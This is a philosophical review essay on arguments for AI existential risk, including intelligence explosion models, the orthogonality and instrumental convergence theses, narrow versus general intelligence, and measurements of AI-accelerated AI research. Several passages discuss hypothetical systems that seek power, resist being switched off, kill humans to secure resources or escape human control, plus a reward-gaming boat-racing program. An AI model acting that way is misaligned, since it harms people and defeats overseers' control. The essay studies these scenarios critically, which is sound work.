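In the comments on Fodor's post, one reader replied that several abilities could improve at once by reinforcing one another, as they perhaps did in human evolution. Mathematically, this means replacing the single *I* with a list of abilities, each of which can affect how fast the others grow. For example, suppose a system's programming skill sets how fast its chip design skill improves, and vice versa. Neither skill improves itself and no single number measures the system's intelligence, but both skills grow exponentially.

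Fodor answered that this was possible but that Bostrom had not argued it, and that he was criticising only what Bostrom had written. He added that abilities could just as well interfere with one another, and that the interactions among dozens of them would be very complex. Another commenter pointed out that a machine better than people at every cognitive task would also be better at improving any given ability, and so could build a machine better than itself. Fodor accepted that such a machine would outdo people at designing AI, but denied that exponential growth follows, because how good a system is at something may have little to do with how fast it can improve at it. Being good at chess, for instance, may not help anyone write a better chess program.

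These replies rebut the charge of equivocation but not the objection to exponential growth. A defender can use "intelligence" to mean breadth throughout and still conclude that machines could build better machines, but she cannot say how fast this would happen without evidence about how abilities affect one another. Benthall thinks the argument needs less than breadth at this stage, since an explosion requires only the abilities that bear on improving intelligence.

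He himself objects to the assumption that recalcitrance stays constant. If improvements become harder to find as a system gets better, so that *R* also rises in proportion to *I*, the growth rate levels off and there is no explosion. He tests this on prediction, which he takes to be part of any intelligent activity. A system could predict better by calculating more accurately, calculating faster, starting with better assumptions or getting better data. However, accuracy has a maximum, and hardware limits speed. In his model, the starting assumptions are by definition whatever the system did not learn from data, so it has no intelligent way to improve them. It can get more data only by interacting with the outside world.

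Benthall makes a good case that a program could not become superintelligent just by rewriting itself. But we can infer little about danger from a limit on performance unless we know the limit is near the human level. The case is also weaker for a program whose owners keep supplying it with chips and data, as AI companies do.

*Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* adds practical reasons for slow growth. Fodor expects a superintelligent system to have many specialised parts, which engineers could fit together only by trial and error. New technology also requires physical experiments, which faster computers do not speed up, and factories, which take years to build. A commenter replied that narrow AI programs had recently gone from below to above human level quite quickly on several tasks, but warned that such comparisons depend heavily on the choice of cases. None of these points depends on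 what "intelligence" means, and evidence that AI now speeds up AI research is directly relevant to them. Fodor thinks superhuman AI is quite likely to arrive, even if it takes decades or a century, so he is arguing mainly against a sudden takeover.

### The singularity claim and the orthogonality thesis

Müller and Cannon's charge concerns the later question of what the superintelligent machine would do once it exists. They reconstruct the standard argument as follows.

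1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and humans would be unable to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity.

They call the first premise the singularity claim. The second is the orthogonality thesis, Bostrom's name for the view that an agent's intelligence does not fix its final goals, the things it pursues for their own sake. The name refers to lines at right angles, like the axes of a graph, where a point's position on one axis does not fix its position on the other. The argument needs a premise like this because, without it, one could hope that a sufficiently intelligent machine would also be good.

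Müller and Cannon think that each premise is true if we read it charitably, but that the charitable readings differ. We believe that a superintelligence would escape control because we imagine something like ourselves with much more ability. We believe that it could have any goal because we imagine a system that searches for means to whatever end someone has given it. With *g* for general and *i* for instrumental, the argument becomes:

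1. Superintelligent*g* AI is a realistic prospect, and humans would be unable to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence*i* can go with any goals.
3. So superintelligent*g,i* AI poses an existential risk for humanity.

In this form the argument is invalid, for the same reason as the chess argument. Müller and Cannon also consider the reply that general intelligence includes instrumental intelligence. They answer that the orthogonality thesis would then hold only for the instrumental part, and the rest of a general intelligence might include the ability to think about its goals. Fodor made almost the same complaint three years earlier. He wrote that Bostrom needs intelligence to be broad to give his machine its superpowers, but then treats it as planning ability to explain why the machine would keep its goal of making paperclips.

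Müller and Cannon consider whether a defender could rescue the argument by using one sense of intelligence in both premises. They first try general intelligence. People can reflect on their goals and sometimes change them, even on ethical grounds. Someone brought up to count grains of sand could come to wonder whether this was a good use of a life. An intellect that greatly exceeded ours should be able to do the same, so if "intelligence" means general intelligence, the orthogonality thesis needs substantial new support.

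Müller and Cannon then try instrumental intelligence, where the contrast between general and instrumental overlaps with the contrast between general and narrow. Game-playing programs already have a great deal of instrumental intelligence, so they ask how such a program would ever consider anything outside its game. They take an example from the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro, who imagined a computer with the goal of playing the best possible chess. It works out that it will play better with more computing power and a secure electricity supply, and perhaps that killing all humans is the safest way to get them. To reach that conclusion, it must look beyond chess moves to the wider situation, which Müller and Cannon regard as a mark of general intelligence. An adult who loses to a child on purpose also looks at the wider situation, because the point of the game was for both of them to enjoy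 it.

Müller and Cannon suspect that defenders of the argument widen instrumental intelligence enough for a system to threaten the world, but not enough for it to question its goals. Their example is a vastly improved Go program. In the usual story, the program can think that it will lose if someone turns it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent, but it cannot think that a promise is worth keeping or that some things are more important than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon see no reason why it could have the first kind of thought but not the second.

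Müller and Cannon discuss two ways to repair the argument. A defender might say that no goal is better than any other, so there is nothing to discover by reflecting on goals, or that the machine could see what was right but have no motive to do it. They reply that the first assumption needs a defence that nobody had given, and that the second would make the orthogonality thesis unnecessary. They still think highly capable instrumental AI could do great damage if people designed or used it badly, and they admit that they could well be wrong about the argument itself.

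### Judging a new goal by the present one

Within months, the mathematician Häggström (2021) replied in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He accepts that a superintelligence could reflect on its goals, since by Bostrom's definition it would be better than we are at practically every kind of thinking, including ethics. But he disputes what that reflection would lead to.

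A machine whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible might consider preserving ecosystems instead. It would compare the two goals by how many paperclips each would lead to, because it hasn't changed its goal yet. Switching to ecosystems would normally mean fewer paperclips, so it would keep its present goal. Häggström allows for odd exceptions. For example, a more powerful machine might threaten to destroy every paperclip unless the first machine gave up its goal, and promise to maintain a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips if it agreed. Switching would then lead to more paperclips.

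This answers Müller and Cannon's point that the line is arbitrary. When Omohundro's chess computer starts to think about electricity, it widens its search for means but keeps the same goal. Replacing the goal would be a different kind of step, and such a machine would nearly always reject it, however widely it had searched. So a machine could search widely enough to be dangerous and still be unlikely to adopt a better goal.

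Häggström separates two senses in which a thought can be "accessible" to the improved Go program. A thought is weakly accessible if the program can consider it, and strongly accessible if the program can also conclude that it is true. Every thought that people can have would be weakly accessible to a superintelligence, including the thought that killing all humans would be bad. Greater intelligence does not make every thought more strongly accessible, because an intelligent system is harder to persuade of falsehoods, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. If "bad" means "leading to fewer wins at Go", then it is false that killing all humans is bad when everything else, including the number of wins, stays equal. If "bad" means "causing more suffering than pleasure", the program could agree that the killing would be bad and still carry on, because it has no goal of reducing suffering.

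Häggström has shown, I think, that the argument can keep to one sense of "intelligence", roughly Legg and Hutter's.

By Stoneham's test, a defender who uses one sense of "intelligence" throughout and gives reasons for both premises is not equivocating, even if some of her reasons are poor. But Häggström starts with a machine that is already superintelligent. He does not explain how a program confined to a board game would become superintelligent, so he leaves Müller and Cannon's question about stepping outside the game unanswered. That question is about how narrow ability becomes general, and a theory of how agents treat their goals cannot settle it.

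Häggström's account of goals also has a weak point, which he acknowledges. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked him why such an intelligent machine could not move beyond paperclips and see that ecosystems were worth more. Häggström replied that a machine that did this would never have had the goal of maximising paperclips, only of making them until it found something worthier. He concedes that this is slightly circular, because it assumes that a machine can have the kind of stable final goal that is in dispute. His argument does not show that a machine with aims as unsettled as most people's would keep them.

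### Moral knowledge and moral motives

Häggström also leaves open the possibility that objective moral truths would move any sufficiently intelligent agent. This would protect us only if such truths exist, intelligent agents can discover them, and knowing them compels an agent to act on them. Häggström calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He doubts it but gives it some probability, and concludes that it lowers the risk without removing it.

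Even if all three held, people might not survive. Bostrom considers the possibility that morality requires maximizing pleasure. A machine acting on that principle might turn all available matter, including human brains, into something that produces pleasure more efficiently. Müller and Cannon think there are some arguments that human extinction would be ethically best, although they do not endorse the conclusion.

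In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024), Dung defends the orthogonality thesis by separating moral understanding from moral motivation. A superintelligence might write the world's best ethics papers and have no wish to follow their recommendations. This is also a good reply to Fodor, who found it extraordinarily unlikely that an agent able to ponder moral dilemmas and interpret poetry would go on caring only about paperclips. His commenters pointed to people who understood literature or moral philosophy well and wanted terrible things. Fodor conceded that such an agent might have goals opposed to human values, and insisted only that they would not be so narrow. That is a large concession, because an agent pursuing a sophisticated goal could cause people's deaths just as easily as one pursuing a narrow goal.

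One can object that humans do revise their deepest goals. Dung suggests that our final goals may really be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which nobody revises. But people have starved themselves for a cause, which counts against this. His better suggestion is that goals and reasoning may be closely connected in humans but much less so in machines, if engineers set a machine's goals by a separate process.

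Dung also argues that moral internalism offers less protection than it seems to. Internalists hold that anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something has some motive to do it. If a machine announced that killing is wrong and then killed everyone, Dung says, an internalist would conclude that it had not made a genuine moral judgement, but this would not prevent the deaths. In a 2020 survey of philosophers, about 41% of specialists in the nature of morality accepted or leaned towards internalism, and about 65% accepted or leaned towards moral realism. Support for internalism is not support for Häggström's Tall Order, which requires the stronger claim that intelligence itself brings an agent to make genuine moral judgements and act on them.

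Dung cites reinforcement learning as evidence that goals and ability can vary independently. In this training method, a program tries actions and adjusts itself to earn a higher numerical reward. Engineers can train programs to pursue almost any reward, including very simple ones such as the score in a video game. Programs have also become extremely good at collecting rewards that made no sense, as the boat-racing program did.

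This is an inference from narrow systems to superintelligence. Dung says it works only if engineers can train systems to solve a wide range of real-world tasks with many different rewards, as they can train skill at a video game. He calls this an open question, and adds that the reasoning may not extend to systems trained in other ways, because it is harder to say what counts as a final goal for them.

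### Objections to the premises themselves

Other writers attack the orthogonality thesis directly. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls the paperclip scenario highly unrealistic because it assumes an absolute separation between intelligence and values. It argues that animals evolved to perceive and learn what helped them survive and flourish, so their intelligence was never neutral about ends. That may well be true of animals, but the orthogonality thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, and engineers can train a machine for purposes that have nothing to do with its survival. Even if intelligence always comes with values, a tiger's values are bad for deer, and a machine's could likewise be bad for people.

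*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, a post on the forum LessWrong, comes closer to Müller and Cannon's position. It argues that a system capable of general reflection would not keep an arbitrary goal fixed, because a stupid goal would hinder its thinking. Such a system would tend to pursue more intelligence, though the post does not predict that it would become kind. If so, the orthogonality thesis is false in an important way and humans are still in danger, because a machine that wanted intelligence above all else could have as much use for our electricity as one that wanted paperclips. Anyone who hopes that reflection will make machines safe has to show that it would lead them to adopt good goals as well as abandon stupid ones.

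The orthogonality thesis is also weaker than some of its users suppose, because a superintelligence that could have any goal might still be unlikely to have a bad one. The philosopher Peter Railton, whom Dung discusses, suggests that learning to respond to moral considerations may be closely connected to learning to respond to evidence, so that highly capable systems would usually learn both. Dung notes that this is compatible with the thesis as stated, but would undermine the argument for existential risk if it meant that nearly all superintelligences had decent goals. He again replies that moral ability is not the same as moral motivation. He concludes that the risk is significant if superintelligence is likely and giving it harmless goals is very difficult, and he describes both as strong assumptions.

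The argument must also explain why a machine with a bad goal would threaten humanity. Häggström and Bostrom appeal to the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that agents with very different final goals would tend to pursue some of the same means, such as self-preservation and resources. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that the leading defences of this thesis do not establish a version strong enough to support the argument that power-seeking AI poses an existential risk. Some money and electricity would plausibly be useful for almost any goal, but the argument for extinction requires a machine that would seek enough power to escape human control and would consider this worth the risk of a fight.

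## The case that narrow results are evidence of general intelligence to come

Someone can accept every criticism of wishful names and first steps and still think that narrow results tell us something about what is coming. On this view, a victory at Go is interesting mainly because it shows how machines acquire abilities. The defenders need a premise to get from there to general intelligence, and they have offered at least four:

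1. Some problem-solving abilities work across very different kinds of problem, and machines can have them.
2. A learning method that masters several narrow tasks can be extended to most of the tasks people do.
3. Training one system on a broad enough objective gives it many abilities at once, and more such training will keep adding to them.
4. A system that is good at AI research, even if it is good at little else, can bring about systems that are good at nearly everything.

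Each of these premises could be false. If some abilities work across many kinds of problem, a general machine is possible, though it might be centuries away. The other premises describe routes to such a machine, and the defenders need only one of them to work.

### The argument without the words "general intelligence"

Maciej Cegłowski set out Bostrom's argument and then parodied it in *Superintelligence* (Idle Words, 2016), a talk he gave at a web conference in Zagreb that October. In the parody, engineers build a robot that tells jokes. The robot becomes good enough to help with its own redesign, spends a weekend rewriting itself, and by Monday is so funny that everyone who hears it dies laughing.

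Cegłowski first objected that "general intelligence" can mean different things depending on the context, including human-like reasoning, skill at designing AI, an understanding of how people behave, proficiency with language or the ability to make correct predictions. A program could have one of these abilities without the others.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, replied in 2017 with *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence*, which restates his complaint as a charge of equivocation. MIRI agrees that a lot of "low-grade futurism" makes this mistake but says it knows of no example in Bostrom. (Fodor offered an example the next year, in his objection to the self-improvement argument.) MIRI says that the best arguments do use vague terms, because nobody has a good formal theory of the concepts involved, but that a vague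 term can keep the same vague meaning throughout an argument.

MIRI also makes its case without the phrase, to show that the argument doesn't depend on it. Readers can then dispute any step without first agreeing on what intelligence is. MIRI argues that people who have more working memory or think faster do better at almost every demanding mental task. Humans, unlike mice, can build submarines, particle accelerators and medicines. Whatever makes the difference must have evolved to solve other problems, and the brain has no separate part for marine engineering. Such flexible abilities help with planning and invention, which help to win conflicts. Finally, machines would be easier to redesign than brains, and much easier to copy.

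This answers the charge of equivocation. The premise would be false if people used separate mental equipment for physics, chemistry and engineering, which seems very unlikely. However, MIRI's evidence is about brains. People are proof that a flexible problem-solver can exist, but this doesn't show that a program that is good at Go has any of the same flexibility. For example, more memory helps a chess program only with chess, unlike more working memory in a person, which helps with nearly everything.

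Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, and his colleague Nate Soares are also relaxed about labels. On the website for their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they begin their answer to *Isn't ChatGPT already a general intelligence?* (2025) with "You could call it that if you'd like." They usually avoid "AGI" because people mean several things by it, and they define two terms of their own. Superhuman AI has whatever "spark of generality" separates humans from chimps, and is clearly better overall than the smartest individual people at solving problems and working out what is true, though the best humans may still beat it at a few tasks. Superintelligent AI is so far ahead that even large groups of people could not compete with it in any domain of practical importance.

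No game program comes close to meeting either definition, so nobody could use them to make the chess argument. But "spark of generality" names a quality without describing it, as Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge. They write that today's systems might close the gap with more scale alone, or might need one new algorithm, or four, and that nobody knows. So their claim that AI will surpass people "at some point" keeps a fixed meaning, but we can't use it to tell how much closer a new result brings us.

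They also say that the book mostly uses "superhuman" and "superintelligent" interchangeably, which is risky because the definitions are so far apart. A reader can accept that machines will do somewhat better than the best people at most things without accepting that whole countries would be helpless against them. Yudkowsky and Soares think that the weaker kind of system could also cause human extinction, but that claim needs its own argument.

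### One method, many narrow systems

In 2021 several readers told Scott Alexander that existing algorithms were narrow and lacked what it takes to become superintelligent. He replied in *Highlights From The Comments On Acemoglu And AI*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, and called the distinction between narrow and general AI "a spook". He thought the distinction might be useful terminology but would confuse people who took it for a deep fact about machines.

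He asks readers to imagine a simple formula that helps decide who gets parole by combining a few numbers, such as the prisoner's age and the severity of the crime. The formula can't play chess, and it will never become superintelligent. A trained Go player is narrow in much the same way, but the learning procedure that produced it is more general. It starts with no strategy and learns by playing against itself. DeepMind also applied it to chess and the Japanese game shogi, and produced a world-beating player each time.

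Alexander then says that this procedure couldn't learn to invent rockets, because inventing a rocket is not a board game that a program can play against itself. He concludes that the procedure is neither completely narrow nor completely general. He expects researchers to keep widening what such procedures can learn, from one game to all board games, then video games, writing and art, and eventually whole careers.

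People use the name "AlphaZero" for both a training procedure and the networks it produces, which makes the two easy to confuse. DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and the one that learned chess could not play Go, but "AlphaZero mastered chess, Go and shogi" sounds like praise for one versatile player. A speaker who credits a single trained system with the range of the whole procedure is equivocating. Someone who claims only that the procedure has a wide range, and that later procedures will have a wider one, is making a forecast that would fail if each new area of work needed its own methods and parts.

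In their long-running "foom" debate, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson had already argued over whether one AI system could suddenly outgrow the rest of the world. In October 2017 DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that learned without any human games. *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (Yudkowsky, 2017) presents it as evidence for Yudkowsky's side. As he understood Hanson, rapid gains across many areas were unlikely because an AI would need a great deal of accumulated knowledge and many specialised parts, which different companies would have to supply. But AlphaGo Zero discarded centuries of human Go knowledge and played better without it. It had one neural network where the earlier AlphaGo had two, it came from a single laboratory, and it passed human level after three days of playing itself.

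Yudkowsky also stressed how fast Go programs had improved. In about two years they had gone from never having come close to beating a professional to being so far ahead that the contest no longer interested anyone, and they had done it without redesigning themselves. He wrote that he would have lost money betting against progress that fast. He conceded that AlphaGo "clearly isn't a general AI", but he thought Go programs should not have improved this way if progress had to be slow and specific to each domain.

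Hanson replied within days that computer science already had many simple, general tools that beat people at scattered tasks. Software can sort a list or fit a line to data far better than any human. He welcomed AlphaGo Zero as one more such tool, but saw no reason to think it was the last one needed, or nearly the last. Programmers solve most problems with complicated combinations of tools, and managing the complexity is usually the hard part. He added that progress averaged over all domains had been slow, and that at past rates human-level AI might take centuries.

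On his blog, Overcoming Bias, Hanson had answered similar claims about earlier Go programs by arguing that large innovations are rare and that most of the value comes from many small ones. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he said that examples of single innovations that made a big difference to a system's performance could change his mind, as could evidence of important design differences between human brains and those of other primates.

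I think Hanson had the better argument about what AlphaGo Zero itself showed. Go has fixed rules, both players see the whole board, and a computer can easily play millions of games. Nobody can run a company millions of times to see which decisions worked. A commenter in a 2016 forum discussion, *AlphaGo: Mastering the ancient game of Go with Machine Learning*, had also pointed out that Yudkowsky's reasoning about an earlier version "proves too much". When programs beat professionals at checkers and chess, someone could have argued just as plausibly that searching through large numbers of moves was the foundation of intelligence and that only engineering remained, yet chess programs did not lead to general machines.

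Later events gave more support to Yudkowsky's general position. The systems that became broad were language models, which have fairly uniform designs with few parts made for particular subjects. But unlike AlphaGo Zero, which discarded human knowledge, they became broad by training on an enormous amount of human writing, so Hanson was right that accumulated knowledge would matter. He seems to have underestimated how much of it a simple design could absorb, a question Yudkowsky had raised in 2017.

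### One objective, many abilities

OpenAI trained GPT-3, released in 2020, only to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of writing. Predicting text is a broader task than playing chess, because a system that does it well has to learn whatever helps with prediction. Geography helps it finish a sentence about the capital of Peru, arithmetic helps with a worked sum, and French helps with a translation exercise. After training, GPT-3 could translate, answer questions, do simple sums and write short programs, often after seeing only a few examples in its instructions. The same network did all of this, whereas AlphaZero needed a separate one for each game.

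Alexander described such systems as combining "a blob of learning-ability" with a way of pointing the blob at a problem and a lot of data. He wrote that OpenAI's programs could write essays, compose music and generate pictures without a separate brilliant team for each task. He thought brains work similarly. A human brain is remarkably like a rat's but much bigger, which suggested to him that making a working learner bigger can be enough.

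Cegłowski gave nearly the same description in 2016 but drew the opposite conclusion. He said that AI was succeeding because people trained relatively simple neural networks on massive amounts of data, and that this looked nothing like the intricate, self-improving algorithm in the superintelligence story. He was right that the systems were simple, but that is evidence against general intelligence only if general intelligence has to be complicated.

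Claude, a family of models from the company Anthropic, is a present-day example. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* describes Anthropic's own figures on how its staff use AI. Lawyers there now get through more contracts, the accounts department processes more invoices, salespeople close more deals, and managers contribute twice as many changes to the company's code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimated that Claude Mythos Preview could handle tasks of at least 16 hours, near the limit of what METR could measure. Anthropic has an interest in praising its own product, but nobody could have claimed such a range of uses for Deep Blue, even as an exaggeration, because it only played chess.

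It is less clear how much of this breadth came from a single objective. Developers now follow text prediction with extensive training on programming, mathematics and office work, so a current model's range partly reflects what its developers decided to teach it. If most of the range came from this extra training, the premise would be much weaker, because someone would have to prepare training for each remaining human ability.

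Ben Goertzel doubts that the range is the right kind of breadth. In *Generative AI vs. AGI*, Goertzel (2023) calls language models "closed-scope" systems, because they can do only some of the tasks that people have already demonstrated on the Internet. Those tasks are far more than any one person could master, so the models seem general, but he thinks the set is still closed. People, by contrast, regularly do things that nobody knew how to do a hundred years earlier. On Goertzel's view, a model trained on everything written before 1900 might produce excellent Victorian essays, but we should not expect it to invent the transistor.

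Goertzel also disputes the continuity that Alexander assumes. His "core AGI hypothesis" is that building a system with broad scope and a strong ability to generalise differs qualitatively from building a narrower one. He concluded that enlarging language models was not a practical way to reach human-level AGI with any realistic amount of computing power, though they could be an important part of a different design.

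He was assessing mid-2023 models, and some of his assessment is out of date. He listed a limited capacity for complex multi-step reasoning among their weaknesses, which is hard to reconcile with a model that completes sixteen-hour tasks. His main claim is harder to test, because a long task may still be of a familiar kind, and a model may finish it by combining published techniques. Testing the claim requires evidence about work whose results nobody has written down yet.

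Alexander had doubts too. He listed three advantages people still had over AI in 2021: bodies that collect useful experience from the world, an ability to learn from far fewer examples, and a system of motivation and attention that researchers do not understand well. He thought the last was the most likely to require a real breakthrough. One of his readers complained that his talk of rapid progress put everything on "some sort of line that ends in AGI", much like Dreyfus's complaint about the first step. Alexander answered that he did think the path was fairly straight and would put the odds at 50% or higher, but he admitted that this was "hardly a 'convincing' argument".

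### AI research as the connecting skill

Even if training on text and office work never produces a general machine, AI systems might still help people discover what would. This idea goes back to Good's argument for an intelligence explosion in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early.

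But Good's argument cannot show that narrow results lead to general intelligence, because it begins with a machine that already has general intelligence and more. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, calls this kind of reasoning a "rhetorical sleight-of-hand" that excuses people from explaining how anyone would build the machine. He compares it to worrying about Tyrannosaurus paddocks before anyone has convinced him that we are close to cloning dinosaurs.

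The version that matters here requires only a system that is good at AI research, which is mostly programming, running experiments and interpreting the results. Newport thought even this was far off, because the best coding models he knew of struggled with anything beyond basic demonstrations. Coding models no longer have that limitation. Anthropic says Claude now writes most of the code the company adopts.

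Cegłowski also doubted that an AI could repeatedly improve itself. A surgeon cannot find the part of her brain that is good at surgery and keep operating on it until she is the best surgeon in history, because brains are too interconnected. He suspected the same of AI systems. MIRI replied that software can benefit from its own discoveries in ways that a surgeon cannot. A program that found a faster way to do its calculations could install the change and immediately work faster, and a better learning algorithm would help it with every new subject. So far, neither view has proved quite right. Models now do much of the work of building their successors, but nobody has shown one rewriting itself over a weekend.

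In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its internal AI research and development Claude does. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026), reports that the company sampled about 15,000 tasks from internal records and sorted them into categories, with 378 categories at the most detailed level. Claude investigated how people did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated how far AI had automated it, on a scale from no AI involvement to complete autonomy. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that, as of August, Claude "leads" 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February, and at least collaborates on more than 90%, but does none of it fully autonomously.

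"Leads" could go on McDermott's list of wishful names. In ordinary English, someone who leads a project decides what the project is. On Anthropic's scale, the word means that the AI can complete most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. The AI would notice a problem, decide what to do about it, test a solution and put it into use only at the top level, which Claude has not reached anywhere. The rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is still remarkable, even though Claude did the rating.

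AI can do a large share of a job without making the job much faster. *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, an article from The Next Web, reports that human code review had become the bottleneck at Anthropic. This is an example of Amdahl's law, which says that the part of a process that hasn't been sped up limits the speed of the whole. If AI did nine-tenths of a job instantly and the rest took people as long as before, the job would go only ten times faster. Business Today reports that Anthropic's AI agents spend about 80% of their session time waiting for a person.

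Outside researchers have since tried to measure the speed itself. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, followed eleven weeks of access to the company's internal data and staff. METR used Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores to compare how quickly the company's models improved before and after October 2025. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's finding that scores rose 1.9 times as fast after that date, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At the earlier rate, one year's progress would have taken about two years.

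Anthropic's recent estimates were lower than METR's. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in its report on Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 times in a later report on Haiku. METR's figure is higher because it includes models that Anthropic has not released.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate that about 80% of the acceleration comes from using AI, mostly as an assistant to human researchers, though METR warns that this number is very uncertain. Overall, METR thinks the true speed-up could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. The earlier period may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent one look faster than it was. In informal polls, Anthropic's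 employees said the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and one person's productivity is not the whole company's.

Even a real doubling might not continue. Whether it does is the subject of *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, in which Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask when AI progress would keep accelerating without any more researchers or computing power. They start with algorithmic efficiency, which goes up when developers need less computing power to train a model of a given ability. Developers have found so many improvements that the training needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 model, fell by a factor of 700 in seven years. Better algorithms affect the search for further improvements in two ways. They change how hard the next improvement is to find, and they produce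 more capable models, which help with the search. Progress keeps accelerating if

*a* + *b* × *c* > 1

Here *a* is the direct effect, meaning the percentage change in the pace of new improvements when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1%. The same 1% rise increases the models' capabilities by *c* per cent, and each 1% of extra capability raises the pace of improvement by *b* per cent. As an invented example, if *a* and *c* are both 0.5 and *b* is 0.6, the total is 0.8, and growth gradually slows down. If the models become twice as useful to researchers, so that *b* is 1.2, the total is 1.1 and growth speeds up. In most industries *a* on its own is well below 1, because people find the easy ideas first, so whether growth speeds up depends largely on how much the models help.

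This makes Good's conclusion testable. He wrote that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines, but Cunningham and colleagues show that it might not, even with research fully automated, if the difficulty of finding new ideas rises quickly enough. It might also fail to follow if research is limited by something that clever models cannot replace, such as computing power for experiments. They estimate that, for an explosion to occur, each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They put the figure at roughly 9% for the period since coding agents appeared, though they think it has been rising.

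They published this in September, before METR's assessment of Anthropic. The two findings are compatible, because a company can move to a faster pace without continuing to accelerate, and because Anthropic's supply of computing power was growing throughout. But METR's result makes it more likely that the 9% figure is now out of date. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next twelve months, although its researchers changed their minds about possible bottlenecks several times and have little confidence in that conclusion. The two groups are not entirely independent, since Cunningham works at METR.

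Even if the acceleration continues, it might be limited to a narrow set of skills. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, such as doing well on benchmarks for AI research, from the broad ones that would matter in the wider economy, and note that the narrow ones could improve quickly while the broad ones hardly improve. METR's measurements cannot rule this out, because the benchmarks consist of well-defined tasks whose answers are easy to check. A model that becomes very good at making training runs cheaper does not thereby learn to negotiate a treaty or run a hospital. Defenders can reply that models acquired their other abilities through cheaper and better training. The strength of that reply depends on whether the premise about broad training is true or Goertzel is right about closed scope.

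The case for AI research as the connecting skill is much stronger than it was when Good or even Yudkowsky first made it, but it depends on evidence that most people cannot inspect. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defends this in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) by arguing that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would give other developers a roadmap, and he may well be right. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that an intelligence explosion may be difficult to detect or rule out in advance, and that nearly all the useful data comes from what companies choose to release.

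## The case that narrow and general intelligence are badly drawn categories

Critics and defenders of the risk arguments disagree about whether a victory at Go brought general intelligence any closer. Both sides assume that narrow programs, people and superintelligent machines can all be placed on a single scale, so that a new system can be closer to human level or further from it. Some philosophers think there is no such scale. If they are right, a critic who places a Go program near the bottom of the scale is making the same mistake as an enthusiast who places it halfway to human level.

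### Intelligence on a single line

Chilson and Schwitzgebel call this assumption the linear model of intelligence. It ranks all intelligent things, at least roughly, from less to more intelligent. Narrow AI ranks below people even when it beats them at its one task, because people can do many other things. AGI ranks level with people, and superintelligence far above them. Chilson and Schwitzgebel find the model in the work of the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who expects narrow AI to broaden until it has humanlike abilities. They also find it in Bostrom's work, which describes machines rising from far below a human baseline to match one person, then match all of humanity, and then surpass it.

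Forecasts of an intelligence explosion can also depend on the model, even though it describes rank rather than speed. Bostrom's equation depends on it by treating intelligence as one quantity.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel first object to "human level" as a benchmark because people keep moving it. Mastery of chess counted as a high point of the human intellect until a machine achieved it. The benchmark also favours our own species. Apes presumably have general intelligence despite being bad at spelling, so machines could just as well be measured against apes. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) adds that "human" does not refer to a single level of performance, and that people are good mainly at the tasks their surroundings and culture have prepared them for.

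Chilson and Schwitzgebel's more serious objection is that there are many ways to combine different abilities into one score, and no good reason to prefer one of them. Suppose, for example, that a system scores 90 out of 100 at mathematics and 30 at making sense of everyday scenes, while a person scores 50 and 80. If the two skills count equally, the person averages 65 and the system 60. If mathematics counts for 70% of the total, the system scores 72 and the person 59. Chilson and Schwitzgebel say that for any Model X that combines abilities into a score, some Model Y will be about as plausible and give a very different answer.

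*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". The paper scores AI models on ten broad abilities taken from a theory of human cognition, each worth 10% of the total. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 57%. The equal weights are meant to favour breadth, which is reasonable, but someone who thought reasoning mattered more than hearing could defend different weights just as well.

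The method of averaging matters as much as the weights. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to the ordinary average because it lets strength in one area make up for weakness in another. A system with full marks on nine abilities and none on the tenth would average 90%, but its geometric mean (the tenth root of the ten scores multiplied together) would be zero. The paper concludes that estimates based on the ordinary average are probably inflated, and that no single number, including its own, can fully capture general intelligence.

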